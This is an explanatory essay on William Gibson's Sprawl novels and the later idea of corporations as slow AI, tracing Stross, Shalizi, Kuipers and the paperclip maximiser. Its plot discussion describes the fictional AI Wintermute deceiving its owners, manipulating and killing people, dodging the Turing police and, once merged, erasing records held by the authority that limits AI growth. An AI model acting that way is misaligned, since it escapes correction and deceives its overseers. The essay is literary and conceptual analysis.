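# William Gibson's corporations as immortal organisms, and the comparison of corporations with AI

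## What did Gibson write about corporations as living things?

William Gibson (born 1948) is an American-Canadian novelist whose first book, *Neuromancer* (1984), gave science fiction much of its picture of a networked future ruled by business. Gibson describes the large corporations of that future as organisms that outlive everyone who works in them. The plot also includes two artificial intelligences (AIs) that belong to a corporate family. Later writers, most explicitly the novelist Charles Stross in 2017, called real corporations a slow kind of AI. People usually quote only part of the *Neuromancer* passage on corporations, and the rest of it complicates the lines they quote.

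*Neuromancer* is the first of three novels in what readers call the Sprawl fiction, named after the continuous city that covers the east coast of the United States in these stories. The other two are *Count Zero* (1986) and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988). Gibson also wrote a handful of short stories in the same setting, beginning with *Johnny Mnemonic* in 1981. The hero of *Neuromancer*, Case, is a hacker whose former employers crippled his nervous system after he stole from them. A man called Armitage pays for the repair and recruits him for a break-in, together with Molly, a hired fighter with surgical implants. Their target is Villa Straylight, the orbital home of the Tessier-Ashpools, a family that runs itself as a corporation. Wintermute, one of the family's two AIs, secretly directs Armitage. It is trying to escape its built-in limits and merge with the other AI, Neuromancer.

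Gibson calls the great firms of this world *zaibatsu*. Historically, a zaibatsu was a Japanese conglomerate controlled by a single family, such as Mitsui or Mitsubishi. In the short story *New Rose Hotel* (1984), Gibson uses the word for "the multinational corporations that control entire economies", whatever their country of origin. The critic Darko Suvin defends the borrowing in *On William Gibson and Cyberpunk SF* (1989–1991). He thinks Japan's "feudal-style capitalism" is an apt template for the corporate monopolies of the 1970s and 1980s, which he regards as a new feudalism. Oddly, though, the historical zaibatsu seem closer to the Tessier-Ashpools than to the faceless companies that Gibson calls by that name, because they were family businesses.

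The biological term for the kind of organism in Gibson's image is "superorganism", a colony, such as an ants' nest or a beehive, whose members work together so closely that biologists can study it as one organism. Coulter (2016), in *Resistance is Futile*, argues that the corporation is a new superorganism, and lists three features of the old ones: the members depend on one another, they divide the labour, and an individual that loses its colony dies. Firms also divide labour, though people are not born into their jobs. The dependence is much weaker in a firm, since a dismissed employee can look for another job.

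Under the rule of perpetual succession, a corporation remains the same legal person when its members die, resign or sell their shares, so a company that signed a lease in 1950 still owes the rent after every signatory has died. The rule doesn't ensure that anyone knows how to run the business, and it applies to a dormant shell company as fully as to a thriving one. Gibson's claim is about the practical question of how a firm keeps working as it loses its people.

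### The zaibatsu passage

Late in *Neuromancer*, Case thinks of the zaibatsus, the corporations that hold power in his world: "Viewed as organisms, they had attained a kind of immortality". He is following Molly through Villa Straylight using a device that relays her senses to him. Old Ashpool, who founded the family that owns the villa, has just died squalidly, and Case is puzzled because it had never occurred to him that anyone so powerful could be so human. Pilsch (2015), a literary scholar, puts the passage about the zaibatsus at the centre of his article on Gibson's insects.

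Case reasons that if an assassin killed a dozen key executives, the firm would survive because people waiting on the ladder below would move up into the vacant posts and inherit what Gibson calls "the vast banks of corporate memory". The argument needs both the successors and the records, since the successors couldn't continue the firm's work without the records, and the records would go unused without anyone to act on them. The arrangement of posts and the store of information persist while particular people pass through, much as cells pass through a body. A few lines later, Case takes the image further and thinks of the zaibatsus as "hives with cybernetic memories, vast single organisms, their DNA coded in silicon".

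Case's argument shows only that a corporation can survive the murder of its executives, which is rarely how firms end. He does not consider bankruptcy, takeover or break-up by a government, none of which requires killing anyone. Gibson also hedges by giving the corporations "a kind of" immortality when they are viewed as organisms. And the thought belongs to Case, a thief who has seen such companies only from outside.

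Gibson makes the same point in *New Rose Hotel*, whose narrator and his partner, Fox, earn their living by helping star scientists defect from one corporation to another. Fox asks the narrator to imagine an alien who comes to identify the dominant form of intelligence on Earth, and says the alien would pick the zaibatsus. "The blood of a zaibatsu is information, not people", he says, and the structure does not depend on the individual lives inside it. Fox places the corporation's life entirely in its information, whereas in *Neuromancer* successors and records together keep the firm alive.

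The plot then carries out something close to the assassination Case imagines. Fox and the narrator lure a brilliant geneticist, Hiroshi Yomiuri, away from Maas Biolabs on behalf of Hosaka, the biggest zaibatsu of all. Hosaka's leading researchers gather round Yomiuri in a laboratory in Marrakech, and Fox is appalled because one bomb would get the whole biology section. Maas instead has the laboratory's DNA synthesiser reprogrammed to build a virus overnight, which kills Yomiuri and several of Hosaka's best people. Hosaka remains as powerful as before. The partners' bank credit vanishes, as does any record of their account, someone throws Fox off a mezzanine in a Tokyo department store, and at the end a Hosaka helicopter is searching for the narrator by his body heat.

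Fox is obsessed with what he calls the Edge, a talent that only a few researchers have and that nobody can write down or copy to a disk. If a zaibatsu's blood is information and people do not matter, as he also believes, it is hard to see why Hosaka should pay a fortune for one man. Both beliefs can hold only if a corporation can survive losing anybody but still needs particular people for new ideas. Fox also exempts Maas from his theory, calling it small, fast, ruthless and "an atavism", a throwback to an earlier type.

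### Tessier-Ashpool as the exception

The same word appears in *Neuromancer* at the same point in the argument. Right after explaining why nobody can kill a zaibatsu, Case decides that Tessier-Ashpool is different, as he has learned from the death of its founder. "T-A was an atavism, a clan", he thinks. Ekman's *Social Simulation in William Gibson's Neuromancer* (2002) quotes this line in its opening sentence. So the corporation at the centre of the novel, which owns the AIs, is Gibson's counter-example to the immortal firm.

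Readers can easily miss Case's exception, partly because of how people quote the passage. *Corporate Identity* (Reiss-Davis, 2005), a set of discussion questions for a course at Brown University, prints the immortality lines and the hive lines but replaces the exception with an ellipsis. Pilsch's quotation omits it too. *Corporations in the Cyberpunk World* (Mazer, 2005), another essay from the Brown course, puts the Tessier-Ashpools first in a list of "large, world-dominating corporations". They are rich, but theirs is the corporation that is dying, so they are a poor model of Gibson's corporate organism.

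For a good part of the novel, Case himself mistakenly associates the Tessier-Ashpool family with a hive. Long before Ashpool's death, he dreams about a wasps' nest that he attacked with a flamethrower when he was fifteen. The nest fell into the alley and broke open, and he saw spiral terraces of hatching cells, with wasps at every stage from egg to adult, "the biological equivalent of a machine gun, hideous in its perfection". In the dream, the Tessier-Ashpool logo is embossed on the side of the nest, as if the wasps had made it. When Case returns to the image after Ashpool's death, he doubts the match and asks himself whether the zaibatsus aren't "more like that". The nest is still horrifying, but it now represents the companies that work instead of the family.

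What Molly finds in Straylight supports his view. The heirs are clones with numbered names, such as 3Jane, and most of them are usually in cold sleep. Ashpool puts his own age at more than two hundred years, "if you count the cold". Case learns that a law firm in London keeps track of the family's powers of attorney and "has to know who's awake and exactly when", so that someone can always legally sign for Tessier-Ashpool. The zaibatsus last by replacing their people, whereas the family tries to last by keeping the same few people, or copies of them, in cold sleep.

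The sleepers don't trust each other either. Ekman describes a house divided against itself. Ashpool murdered his wife, Marie-France Tessier, who had planned to join the family to its AIs, and took control of the company. When he wakes, he has a Jane thawed, sleeps with her and kills her. 3Jane has tampered with the program that controls his cold sleep, which finally drives him to suicide, though Molly walks in on the attempt and shoots him before the overdose can work. Family members have habitually written private exceptions into the programs that protect the house, each for their own purposes, and Gibson likens the result to an immune system that is breaking down and open to infection. The comparison holds as far as it goes, because a body's defences depend on telling what belongs to it from what does not, and every private exception blurs that distinction for one relative's sake. Case's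 team gets in partly because the family has spent decades weakening its own defences.

3Jane recognizes this pattern in an essay on the villa, which she calls "a body grown in upon itself, a Gothic folly". She writes that the family has sealed itself away behind its money and grown inward. She is still describing the clan as an organism, one that is alive in Gibson's sense but sick.

Critics have disagreed about what the sickness is. According to Pilsch, the usual reading treats it as sexual. He quotes Claire Sponsler, who sees the incestuous household as "a lesson in the dangers of tampering with human identity", and Ann Weinstone, who contrasts the wasps and the cloning with the conventional romance of the book's last pages, where Case finds work and a girlfriend. Weinstone reads the insects as an expression of Gibson's own fear of losing his humanity. Pilsch replies that the family has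 corrupted the corporate form more than the flesh. He argues that it could have become "a more perfect hive", but infighting and jealousy among the siblings prevented this, while the zaibatsus succeeded as hives. His strongest evidence is Wintermute's opinion, which Molly passes on to Case, that the AI could have got out long ago if the Tessier-Ashpools had turned into what they wanted to be, but they "screwed up".

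Pilsch has the stronger argument on the main point. Case says explicitly that the clan differs from the zaibatsus and that the zaibatsus match the nest more closely, and neither remark makes much sense if the nest mainly symbolizes perverse reproduction. The sentences Pilsch omits with an ellipsis would have been his strongest evidence. Sponsler and Weinstone are still right about the dream itself, in which breeding horrifies Case and the nest bears the family's logo, but their reading doesn't extend to his remarks about the zaibatsus.

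### People inside the organism

Gibson also considers what happens to people who become part of a corporate organism. Case has always assumed that the real bosses of any industry would be "both more and less than people". He saw this quality in the men who crippled him in Memphis, and he saw a Chiba City dealer called Wage imitate it. He imagines the change as "a gradual and willing accommodation of the machine, the system, the parent organism". He thinks street criminals copy the flat, unfeeling manner because it implies a connection to power higher up. Ashpool doesn't fit this theory, because he dies like a mad old man in a littered room, wearing one velvet slipper.

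Case believes that executives adapt willingly. Reiss-Davis asks whether the people who take such jobs might already have had suitable personalities, which would look the same from outside. A harsher possibility, which Coulter takes from David Korten, a critic of corporate power, is that the corporation expels those who will not comply and replaces them with people who will. In that case, the ladder in the zaibatsu passage would select compliant people, and nobody's character would have to change.

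The phrase "parent organism" also occurs in *New Rose Hotel*, where the narrator compares his contacts at Hosaka to specialised cells that protect the parent organism, and calls himself and Fox mutagens, agents that cause mutations. The contacts are courteous men in a Los Angeles hotel room who say they have to think about it. They show neither malice nor loyalty towards the narrator and Fox.

For Pilsch the extreme case is Armitage. He was once Colonel Corto, a soldier whose commanders betrayed him on a disastrous raid, and he ended up barely functioning in a French hospital. Wintermute reached him there through a computer and built a new personality over what was left of the old one. Molly has noticed that when nobody needs Armitage, he "sits and stares at the wall" until something clicks, and then he sets off on Wintermute's business. Gibson writes that his smile "meant as much as the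 twitch of some insect's antenna". Pilsch calls him the perfect corporate subject and compares him to the frozen heirs, who also wait in storage until they are needed for some function.

The parallel is suggestive, but Armitage is a poor example of the *willing* accommodation Case describes, because he never agreed to anything. An AI built him for a conspiracy against the company that owns it. He also fails at the job. Under the strain of the mission, the Armitage personality collapses and Corto resurfaces, still fighting his old war. Wintermute then kills him by ejecting him into space in a lifeboat with its hatch open. A zaibatsu would have had someone ready to replace him.

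### Virek, and the end of the clan

*Count Zero* is set seven years later. In *Antimancer*, Csicsery-Ronay (1995) argues that Josef Virek fills the place in this novel that the Tessier-Ashpools held in the first. Virek is an immensely rich man whose failing body survives in a vat outside Stockholm. His wealth has become too large and complicated for him to govern. Parts of it act on their own and at times fight one another, a condition he describes as "rebellion in the fiscal extremities". Csicsery-Ronay likens him to the clan because both have spread themselves over many component selves and have trouble controlling them.

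Virek is a third kind of corporate body, and in some ways the strangest. While nobody in a zaibatsu is indispensable, Virek's organisation exists for one man. Even so, it has acquired purposes that he did not give it. He wants to leave his vat for cyberspace, the shared virtual space of the world's computers, and hopes that a mysterious maker of art boxes can move him there. According to SuperSummary's *Count Zero*, a commercial study guide, the search for the maker leads to the derelict data cores of Tessier-Ashpool, which by then is defunct as a company. The guide's chapter summaries also mention a character who has come across an academic theory that Virek is due for some evolutionary change. Before that can happen, he is killed by entities that live in cyberspace and take the form of voodoo gods.

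The boxmaker is a machine intelligence in those abandoned cores that assembles scraps such as old lace, circuit boards and bone into small boxes. Csicsery-Ronay reads the boxes as memorials to the world of the first novel. They also show what happens to corporate memory when no one is left to fill the company's posts. The memory survives and the boxmaker still sorts through it, but nobody uses it to run a company. In *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, 3Jane is dead too, but a recording of her personality survives in the aleph, a storage device of enormous capacity, from which she continues to plot against the living.

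## Where does Neuromancer draw the line between a corporation and an AI?

While Case prepares for the break-in, a courier brings a Chinese virus program that can cut through an AI's defences. Case traces it to a company in Frankfurt that belongs to one in Berne, and three steps further up the chain of ownership he reaches Tessier-Ashpool. So a subsidiary of the family firm has supplied the virus for a raid on the firm's own AI, and the AI seems to be paying for the raid.

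Case raises the problem with the Dixie Flatline, a recording of McCoy Pauley, the dead hacker who trained him. The Flatline guesses that the real job is to cut the "hard-wired shackles" that keep Wintermute from getting any smarter. He adds that he can't see how Case would distinguish "a move the parent company makes" from one the AI makes on its own.

When the Finn, a dealer in stolen software, first told Case that an AI was behind Armitage, Case answered that AIs aren't allowed any autonomy, so it would be the parent corporation. People normally think of a tool and its owner this way. The Flatline doubts only that Case could tell the corporation and the AI apart from outside, so there might still be a difference between them. What Case and Molly later learn inside the villa largely settles whether there is.

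### Citizen, property, defendant

The Finn says that Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship under the Swiss equivalent of "the Act of '53", while Tessier-Ashpool owns the mainframe it runs on and the original software. The Flatline finds this funny and tells Case it is as if he owned Case's brain and everything Case knew, but "your thoughts have Swiss citizenship". Gibson never explains what the citizenship entitles Wintermute to.

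The combination is less strange than he makes it sound, because a company is also a legal person whose shares belong to other people. Tessier-Ashpool is one such company, though nobody has traded a share in it for over a hundred years. But whoever owns Wintermute's mainframe can presumably switch off its ability to think, which shareholders cannot do to a company.

An AI answers to the Turing Registry as well as to its owner. The Registry keeps a record of AIs, and its police decide how intelligent they may become. According to the Flatline, an AI may work hard and buy itself time to write cookbooks, but the moment one starts figuring out how to make itself smarter, "Turing'll wipe it". Every AI, he says, has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". He describes a limit on an AI's intelligence but mentions none on what it may earn.

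Three Turing agents arrest Case in his hotel room on Freeside, the orbital resort that has Villa Straylight at its tip. They charge him with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". They plan to take him to Geneva to testify at the AI's trial, and will kill him if he refuses. One of them, Michele, tells him that he doesn't care about his species, and asks what he expects to earn by helping "this thing to free itself and grow". The Flatline had led Case to expect less than a trial, which treats Wintermute as a defendant rather than as equipment. The agents never mention charging Tessier-Ashpool, but a firm can get into trouble over what it owns. They say that Sense/Net, the media company from which Case's team stole the Flatline, is in difficulty for having owned such a recording.

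Michele also explains how the Registry picked up the trail. The process that the surgeons in Chiba used to repair Case's nervous system led the clinic's owner to apply for seven basic patents, which have given him control of three big groups of medical research companies. "This reverses the usual order of things", she says, and it attracted attention. Presumably no one would have investigated if a large company had taken over the backstreet clinic instead.

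In *Neuromancer*, getting smarter is a capital offence for an AI, but no character treats growth as an offence in a company or mentions a body that limits it in the way the Turing Registry limits AIs. Gibson leaves the reader to draw this contrast. The Flatline describes the shotgun wired to every AI in one chapter, and many chapters later Case reflects that the zaibatsus have "transcended old barriers" and become practically unkillable. Michele, who comes closest to a theory of why AIs need policing, talks about pacts with demons and doesn't mention companies. The contrast therefore rests partly on the novel's silence. Its world has courts, patents and treaties, and it may have competition law that a thief like Case would never run into.

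### Marie-France's plan

The family once intended to eliminate the distinction between itself and its AIs. 3Jane tells Molly this while Molly lies injured and captive in 3Jane's rooms, and Case listens through the link to Molly's senses.

3Jane's mother, Marie-France Tessier, commissioned both AIs. She imagined the family living in symbiosis with them, with "our corporate decisions made for us". 3Jane then corrects herself: "Our conscious decisions, I should say." The correction greatly widens the plan, from work a good manager could do to deliberate choice in general. Tessier-Ashpool would be immortal, a hive, "each of us units of a larger ...". Its members would have very little individual consciousness and would live in what 3Jane calls "animal bliss". They would suffer the more painful kinds of self-awareness only in certain heightened states. Marie-France apparently regarded the evolution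 of the forebrain as "a sort of sidestep".

A zaibatsu replaces the people who make its decisions, whereas Marie-France wanted to keep the same family in place and let AIs make the decisions.

Ashpool strangled Marie-France Tessier in bed. The Finn had heard that she died in "some lab accident". 3Jane says that her father couldn't accept the direction Marie-France intended for the family, and that after her death "all direction was lost" and the family began to burrow into itself. When Molly meets Ashpool, he gives no reason for the murder, but he grumbles about the billions the family paid for the AIs long ago, when they were "rather a racy concept".

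3Jane is an imperfect witness. She never met her father while he was awake, and she knows the murder from a recording in the company's data cores. She knows the plan from nearly a thousand hours of taped diaries by her mother, Marie-France, whom she admits she has never really understood. Still, nothing in the novel contradicts her outline, and Case's glimpse of the structure Marie-France had built in the cores supports part of it. He concludes that Marie-France had seen through the "sham immortality" of cold sleep and, unlike her husband, refused to spend her life in short waking intervals.

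### Who acts after her death?

Wintermute begins with very little power. It waits, using the villa's security and cleaning systems to track objects. Twenty years before the raid, it sees somebody lose the key to the room that holds the family's ceremonial computer terminal. It gets an eight-year-old boy to leave the key in a drawer, then kills him so nobody will find the key. It speaks to 3Jane when she is a child, and she takes the voice for a ghost in the corporate cores. Later it gives her "the odd hint" about how to tamper with the program that controls her father's cold sleep. It finds Corto in the French hospital and makes him the first member of its team. It also contacts the elders of Zion, an orbital colony of Rastafarians, plays them music and tells them to help Molly.

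When the Turing agents march Case across a bridge, Wintermute uses a small drone to kill one and sweep another off the edge, and a gardening robot to kill the third. Afterwards it says that it had to ("Hadda").

The company responds to the raid. Its cores wake Ashpool and tell him that something is happening and that the AIs are mad. He promises to deal with it, but by the time Molly finds him he is killing himself. The villa's security systems keep trying to go to full alert, and Wintermute keeps blocking them. An older brother, 8Jean, is away in Australia on business, and the Flatline suspects that Wintermute arranged the trip.

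One could read all this as the company's policy, with Wintermute carrying out the founder's instructions decades after her death. The best evidence is Wintermute's own account of its motives. It tells Case that it is under a compulsion, like salmon that have to swim upstream, and that it doesn't know why, though its speculations would take a couple of his lifetimes to relate. At the end of the book Case decides that Marie-France "must have built something into Wintermute" that drove it to free itself and unite with Neuromancer. Case is inferring this, but 3Jane independently suspects that her mother ordered special capacities designed into both AIs. A company can be bound by a lease that dead people signed, and perhaps Wintermute is similarly bound by an order that nobody is left to cancel.

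But the policy was for the family to join the AIs, and Wintermute shows no interest in that part. It helps drive Ashpool, the head of the family, to suicide, and it deceives or manipulates the rest. The family had also abandoned the policy, however criminally, when Ashpool took control, and nobody after him revived it.

Neuromancer is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the two AIs are carrying out Marie-France's policy. She commissioned it too, the same company owns it, and it calls her "my lady", yet it opposes the merger almost to the end. It stops Case's brain for five minutes and holds him on a simulated beach with Linda Lee, his dead girlfriend, hoping that he will stay. 3Jane recognises the beach from his description as the one in Morocco where Marie-France, her mother, worked out the basis of her philosophy as a girl, so Neuromancer is using Marie-France's own memories to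 obstruct the merger.

The Turing police assume that Wintermute acts for itself, and most of its conduct supports this. It deceives both its owners and its accomplices, and says it prefers improvising to planning. The obvious objection is that it was built with a compulsion to unite with Neuromancer, the other AI. Wintermute pursues this union even though it expects not to survive it: "I don't exist, after that. I cease." It later revises this, saying that the parts of it that exist now will still be there, inside something much bigger.

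The objection shows only that Wintermute didn't choose its goal. A salmon doesn't choose its urge to swim upstream, but it still does the swimming itself. Wintermute's compulsion explains why it wants the merger, but it has to find the means itself, and those include killing. Marie-France cannot have chosen those means, because she was already dead. Ashpool had been asleep for thirty years before the raid, so he must have strangled her before that, at least ten years before the boy was killed over the key.

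The remaining possibility is that the Flatline was right in a stronger sense than he meant, and there is no fact about whether the corporation or the AI is acting. One scene seems to support this view. When Case arrives at the villa's dock with Maelcum, the Zionite pilot, a workman comes out to meet them because Wintermute has put a picture of 8Jean on his monitor. Faced with two armed strangers, he asks whether this is a loyalty test. He works for Tessier-Ashpool and cannot tell whether an order comes from the family or from its AI. The company's two AIs also generate the wall of defensive software around its data, so Wintermute is attacking a barrier it helps maintain. As Case breaks through, Gibson describes the data inside as a city that is "the mind of Tessier-Ashpool S.A."

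Wintermute encourages the same confusion. In an earlier conversation it says that it caused Case's dream of the wasps' nest by tapping the memory and showing it to him with the hologram equipment in his hotel window. It wants him angry, because anger will carry him through the run, but it would rather he hated the family than itself. "Same difference", it says. Case replies that the family never did anything to him and that with Wintermute "it's different". Wintermute answers that Tessier-Ashpool made it. Wintermute has the most to gain from spreading the responsibility, and Case's reply is the better one, because an agent has still done what it did even if its maker may share some of the blame.

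The last stage of the raid also distinguishes the corporation from the AIs, because Tessier-Ashpool is still defended when neither AI is resisting any longer. Neuromancer gives up, and the voice of Wintermute warns Case that the danger now comes from the company's internal virus systems. Hundreds of them rise from the towers of data and attack his program.

The Flatline's remark therefore holds for people who can see only the outside of the firm, such as Case with his list of subsidiaries or the workman with his monitor. The reader learns more, and a workable test is to ask who could have called off the plan. The people who run a company can reverse its policy, but nobody at Tessier-Ashpool could reverse Wintermute's. The cores woke Ashpool to do it, and he failed. By this test the raid is the AI's own act, though a dead woman probably gave it the goal.

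Wintermute does need the family for one step. While Case's program breaks into the cores, somebody has to speak a code word to the ceremonial terminal, a jewelled head in a locked room. Wintermute's hardware prevents it from learning the word, even if someone tells it, and it calls itself "that which knoweth not the word". 3Jane knows the word and is the only family member awake in the villa, so in effect the AI needs the consent of the firm's acting head.

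The consent it gets is very compromised. Molly has her hands around 3Jane's throat, and Case shouts that if 3Jane refuses, she will end like her father, building the walls back "tighter and tighter". He admits he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, except that something will change. 3Jane becomes calm, talks briefly about a palace with tiny rooms for the court dwarfs, and gives up the word. It is hard to say whether Molly's hands or Case's argument persuaded her.

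### What the merger produces

Case's final explanation divides the work between the two AIs. *Wintermute was hive mind, decision maker, effecting change in the world outside* (Pasanek, 2015) records the sentence in its title, from page 269 of the original Ace edition, as part of a collection of metaphors for the mind. "Hive mind" is a metaphor, but "decision maker" reads more like a job description. The novel's next sentences give Neuromancer the other job: "Neuromancer was personality. Neuromancer was immortality." Together the AIs cover the decisions and endless life that 3Jane says her mother promised the family.

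Each is poor at the other's work. Wintermute says it doesn't have much of what Case would think of as a personality. To talk to him at all, it has to borrow the face and manner of someone he knows, usually the Finn. It predicts people from profiles, and the profiles fail at bad moments. It had thought Molly was unlikely to walk in on Ashpool's suicide, and Riviera, the illusionist on the team, betrays it because he enjoys doing things for no reason. It compares itself to part of the brain of a man whose lobes have been severed.

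Neuromancer can take in a person and keep that person going. It appears to Case as a boy on the beach and tells him, "I need no mask to speak with you". Linda, who does not know that she is dead, remembers her days on the beach, gets bored, cries and quarrels with Case. The boy says, "To live here is to live", and admits that he does not know her thoughts, which suggests that she is more than a puppet. The Flatline, by contrast, is a fixed recording that wants only to be erased and loses its recent memories when Case unplugs it from a working memory bank.

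In Neuromancer, the merged AI can preserve particular people and also keep making decisions indefinitely. A zaibatsu can only do the second, since it doesn't preserve anyone in particular. The Tessier-Ashpool clan does preserve particular people, but they are hardly ever awake to decide anything.

The merged AI uses these powers to pay off Case, Molly and the Zionites, not to run a business. It also alters the Turing records so that the one authority with power over its growth no longer knows what happened. When it next speaks to Case, through a wall screen in a hotel, it says that it is now the matrix, the whole data network. Case asks whether this is what 3Jane's mother wanted. "No", it says. "She couldn't imagine what I'd be like." When he asks if it is running the world, it replies, "Things aren't different". It talks to its own kind, and has already found another in transmissions from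 the Centauri system recorded in the 1970s.

The family gets nothing that Marie-France planned for it. The AI Neuromancer says that Ashpool killed her before it could read "the book of her days", which seems to mean that it never recorded her. Some months later Case, working in cyberspace, sees three small figures on the edge of a great step of data. He recognises the boy, Linda and himself. Linda waves, and the figure of Case has an arm around her shoulders.

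## How did corporations come to be called slow AI, and what is the argument?

Gibson returned to AI and large companies in August 2010, in an opinion piece for the *New York Times* about Google. Eric Schmidt, the company's chief executive, had told an interviewer that people want Google to tell them what to do next. Gibson (2010), in *Google's Earth*, thinks Schmidt is broadly right. He writes of Google that "we never imagined that artificial intelligence would be like this". Science fiction had foreseen computers that give advice, he says, but had pictured each one as "a genie in a bottle" that somebody could own, like HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. He says Google consists of its users, since every search adds a little to it, and likens it to "a sort of coral reef of human minds".

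His own first novel had come fairly close, because at the end the merged AI tells Case that it is now the whole network. That AI doesn't consist of people, though. In *Google's Earth*, users resemble "individual retinal cells" in an eye that watches everyone. Anyone who types in a query becomes one, whereas a zaibatsu had to hire its people. Gibson calls the users "citizens, but without rights". He notes that Google deals with China according to "profit considerations and strategy", but he never suggests that it has a goal that conflicts with its users' goals. Charles Stross made the claim about conflicting goals that December.

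### The alien invasion

In *Invaders from Mars*, an essay on his blog, the British science fiction writer Stross blames the corporation for so many voters feeling that voting changes nothing. He describes companies as "hive organisms constructed out of teeming workers" who come and go, and concludes that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion". In the extract on the blog ayjay, these organisms pursue growth and profit and avoid pain, which for a company means lawsuits, prosecution or a falling share price. They live for about thirty years on average but could live forever. People who serve them as chief executives or politicians do well, and anyone who resists gets "steamrollered".

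Less than two weeks earlier, the statistician Cosma Shalizi had argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the Singularity, the predicted moment when technology starts changing too fast for anyone to foresee the results, had already happened during the industrial revolution. Part of his evidence is the growth of markets and bureaucracies, which he calls "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing". Shalizi is much more careful than Stross about attributing motives to such systems. He says they have a "drive" to expand, but considers the words "agenda" and "purpose" too human.

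The economist Donald Boudreaux was among those who replied to Stross almost at once. In *Open Letter to Charlie Stross*, Boudreaux (2010) argues that the description fits governments better, because he can refuse to buy from a company but has to obey the state. That is true of customers, but Stross's complaint was that companies had captured the state, and nobody can avoid that by buying from a different company.

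Paul Krugman, an economist and *New York Times* columnist, made a more damaging objection. *From Flannel To Armani* (Cujo359, 2010) quotes him as saying that the man in the grey flannel suit, the conformist executive of the 1950s, has given way to a man in an expensive Armani suit who is out for himself. Krugman writes that Lehman, AIG and Anglo Irish, three firms that failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis, "were not cases of immortal hive-minds at work" but of "kleptocrats run wild", who often brought their companies down while enriching themselves. Stross had said that the corporation co-opts its executives, but at these firms the executives seem to have used the corporation for their own ends, and a corporation that its executives can destroy is hard to describe as an immortal organism.

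Readers of Futurismic (2010), a science fiction website, argued over the two positions. One suggested that the kleptocrats could accumulate so much partly because, given how companies work, their colleagues weren't going to challenge them. This explains the crisis better than the hive or the thieves alone. Another reader, apparently signing as Wintermute, said the corporation-as-organism idea sounds good in cyberpunk novels but lets rich people blame the company for what they did themselves. This reader preferred to compare a corporation to a car, which somebody is always driving. The name is an odd choice for someone making that argument, since Gibson's Wintermute tried to blame Tessier-Ashpool for its own conduct.

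Peter Frase, a socialist writer, liked Stross's essay but thought the alien was capital, not the corporation. *Marx’s Theory of Alien Nation* (Frase, 2010) uses Marx's formula M–C–M′, in which somebody uses money (M) to produce and trade commodities (C) in order to end up with more money (M′). The process can continue indefinitely because the money it yields can always be reinvested. Marx thought that capitalists come to want what this process requires, and he called capital "an alien power" that workers themselves produce. On this view the corporation is only one of the forms capital takes, so capital would remain even if corporations were abolished. Frase adds that a robot takeover would be a better science fiction allegory, since people made this alien.

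### Agents made of people

Other writers took the comparison with machines more literally. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the reasoning and AI risk forum LessWrong, describes an AI that uses people as components, each doing part of a task, and says most readers probably belong to one already. "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", one whose goals are bad for people. The post compares corporations to the AI of the 1970s because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

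The best argument that a company has goals of its own comes from the discussion under the post. Joe, an imaginary Apple employee, wants more money for himself. If employees simply steered the company to suit themselves, Apple would try to make money for Joe, but it tries to make money for Apple instead. The company seems to have adopted the same kind of goal as Joe with itself as the beneficiary, which suggests that nobody like Joe is consciously directing it. Other commenters pointed out two problems with this argument. Executive pay suggests that a sufficiently senior Joe does get the company to work for him, which is roughly Krugman's point. Making money for Apple is also an indirect way of making money for its shareholders, who are people with retirements to pay for.

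One commenter, presumably the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (another commenter calls him Eliezer), found it amusing that people "of a certain political bent" see a superintelligence in corporations but not in governments or religions. He also objected that the label diverted effort from a neglected danger to a cause that millions of people already supported. Someone else replied that the biggest companies now seem more powerful than some governments and have their own legal personality.

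The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers presented the idea in a 2012 academic paper, *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*. io9's *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures are already among us, argues scientist* quotes its abstract and compares it to the opening of a Stross novel. Kuipers considers the risk of a robot takeover very small, and thinks few people recognise that corporations are artificial agents already living among them. He argues that a corporation meets the AI textbook definition of an intelligent agent, which is roughly anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in ways that further its goals. A company that studies its sales figures and changes its prices qualifies. But many harmless things, such as chess programs, also meet the definition, so it can't show that corporations are dangerous.

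James Bridle, an artist and writer, makes a similar argument in a 2022 passage that ayjay quotes below Stross's. When people ask when "real" AI will arrive, Bridle often answers that it is already here: "It's corporations." In Bridle's account, corporations use people as sensors and effectors (the parts that take in information and the parts that act), and the law protects corporations' speech and gives force to their wishes.

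### Paperclips

To explain why a company's goals might hurt people, Stross borrowed the paperclip maximiser from the debate about AI risk. This is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips, including whatever people need to stay alive. In a summary that Caplan (2016) reproduces, Yudkowsky says that it "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use.

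The example rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, however pointless. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, because gaining resources and staying in existence help with nearly every goal.

Stross applied instrumental convergence to companies in December 2017, when he gave a keynote talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. In the published text, Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, dates the invention of AI to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain let anyone register a company for a fee. He means "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". His argument runs as follows:

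1. A corporation is artificial, but the law treats it as a person who can own property, make contracts and sue.
2. Its human parts are replaceable, and that includes the chief executive.
3. It has a stated goal, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance.
4. Whatever the stated goal, a company that makes no money goes bust or a bigger one swallows it.
5. All companies therefore share an unstated goal, which is to bring in revenue, and they may pursue it at the expense of people's welfare.
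6. So paperclip maximisers already exist.

The fourth step is instrumental convergence, and it is hard to dispute for ordinary businesses. The fifth doesn't quite follow from it. Stross says that making money is as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal, but mammals don't try to breathe as much as possible. To get from needing money to maximising it, he has to add something that always pushes for more, which he does by saying that Elon Musk's companies have an architecture "designed to maximize return on shareholder investment". But shareholder return isn't the same as revenue, and people deliberately gave the company that goal. Stross also admits that existing companies, unlike the "naive vision" of a paperclip maximiser, "have multiple agendas", including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

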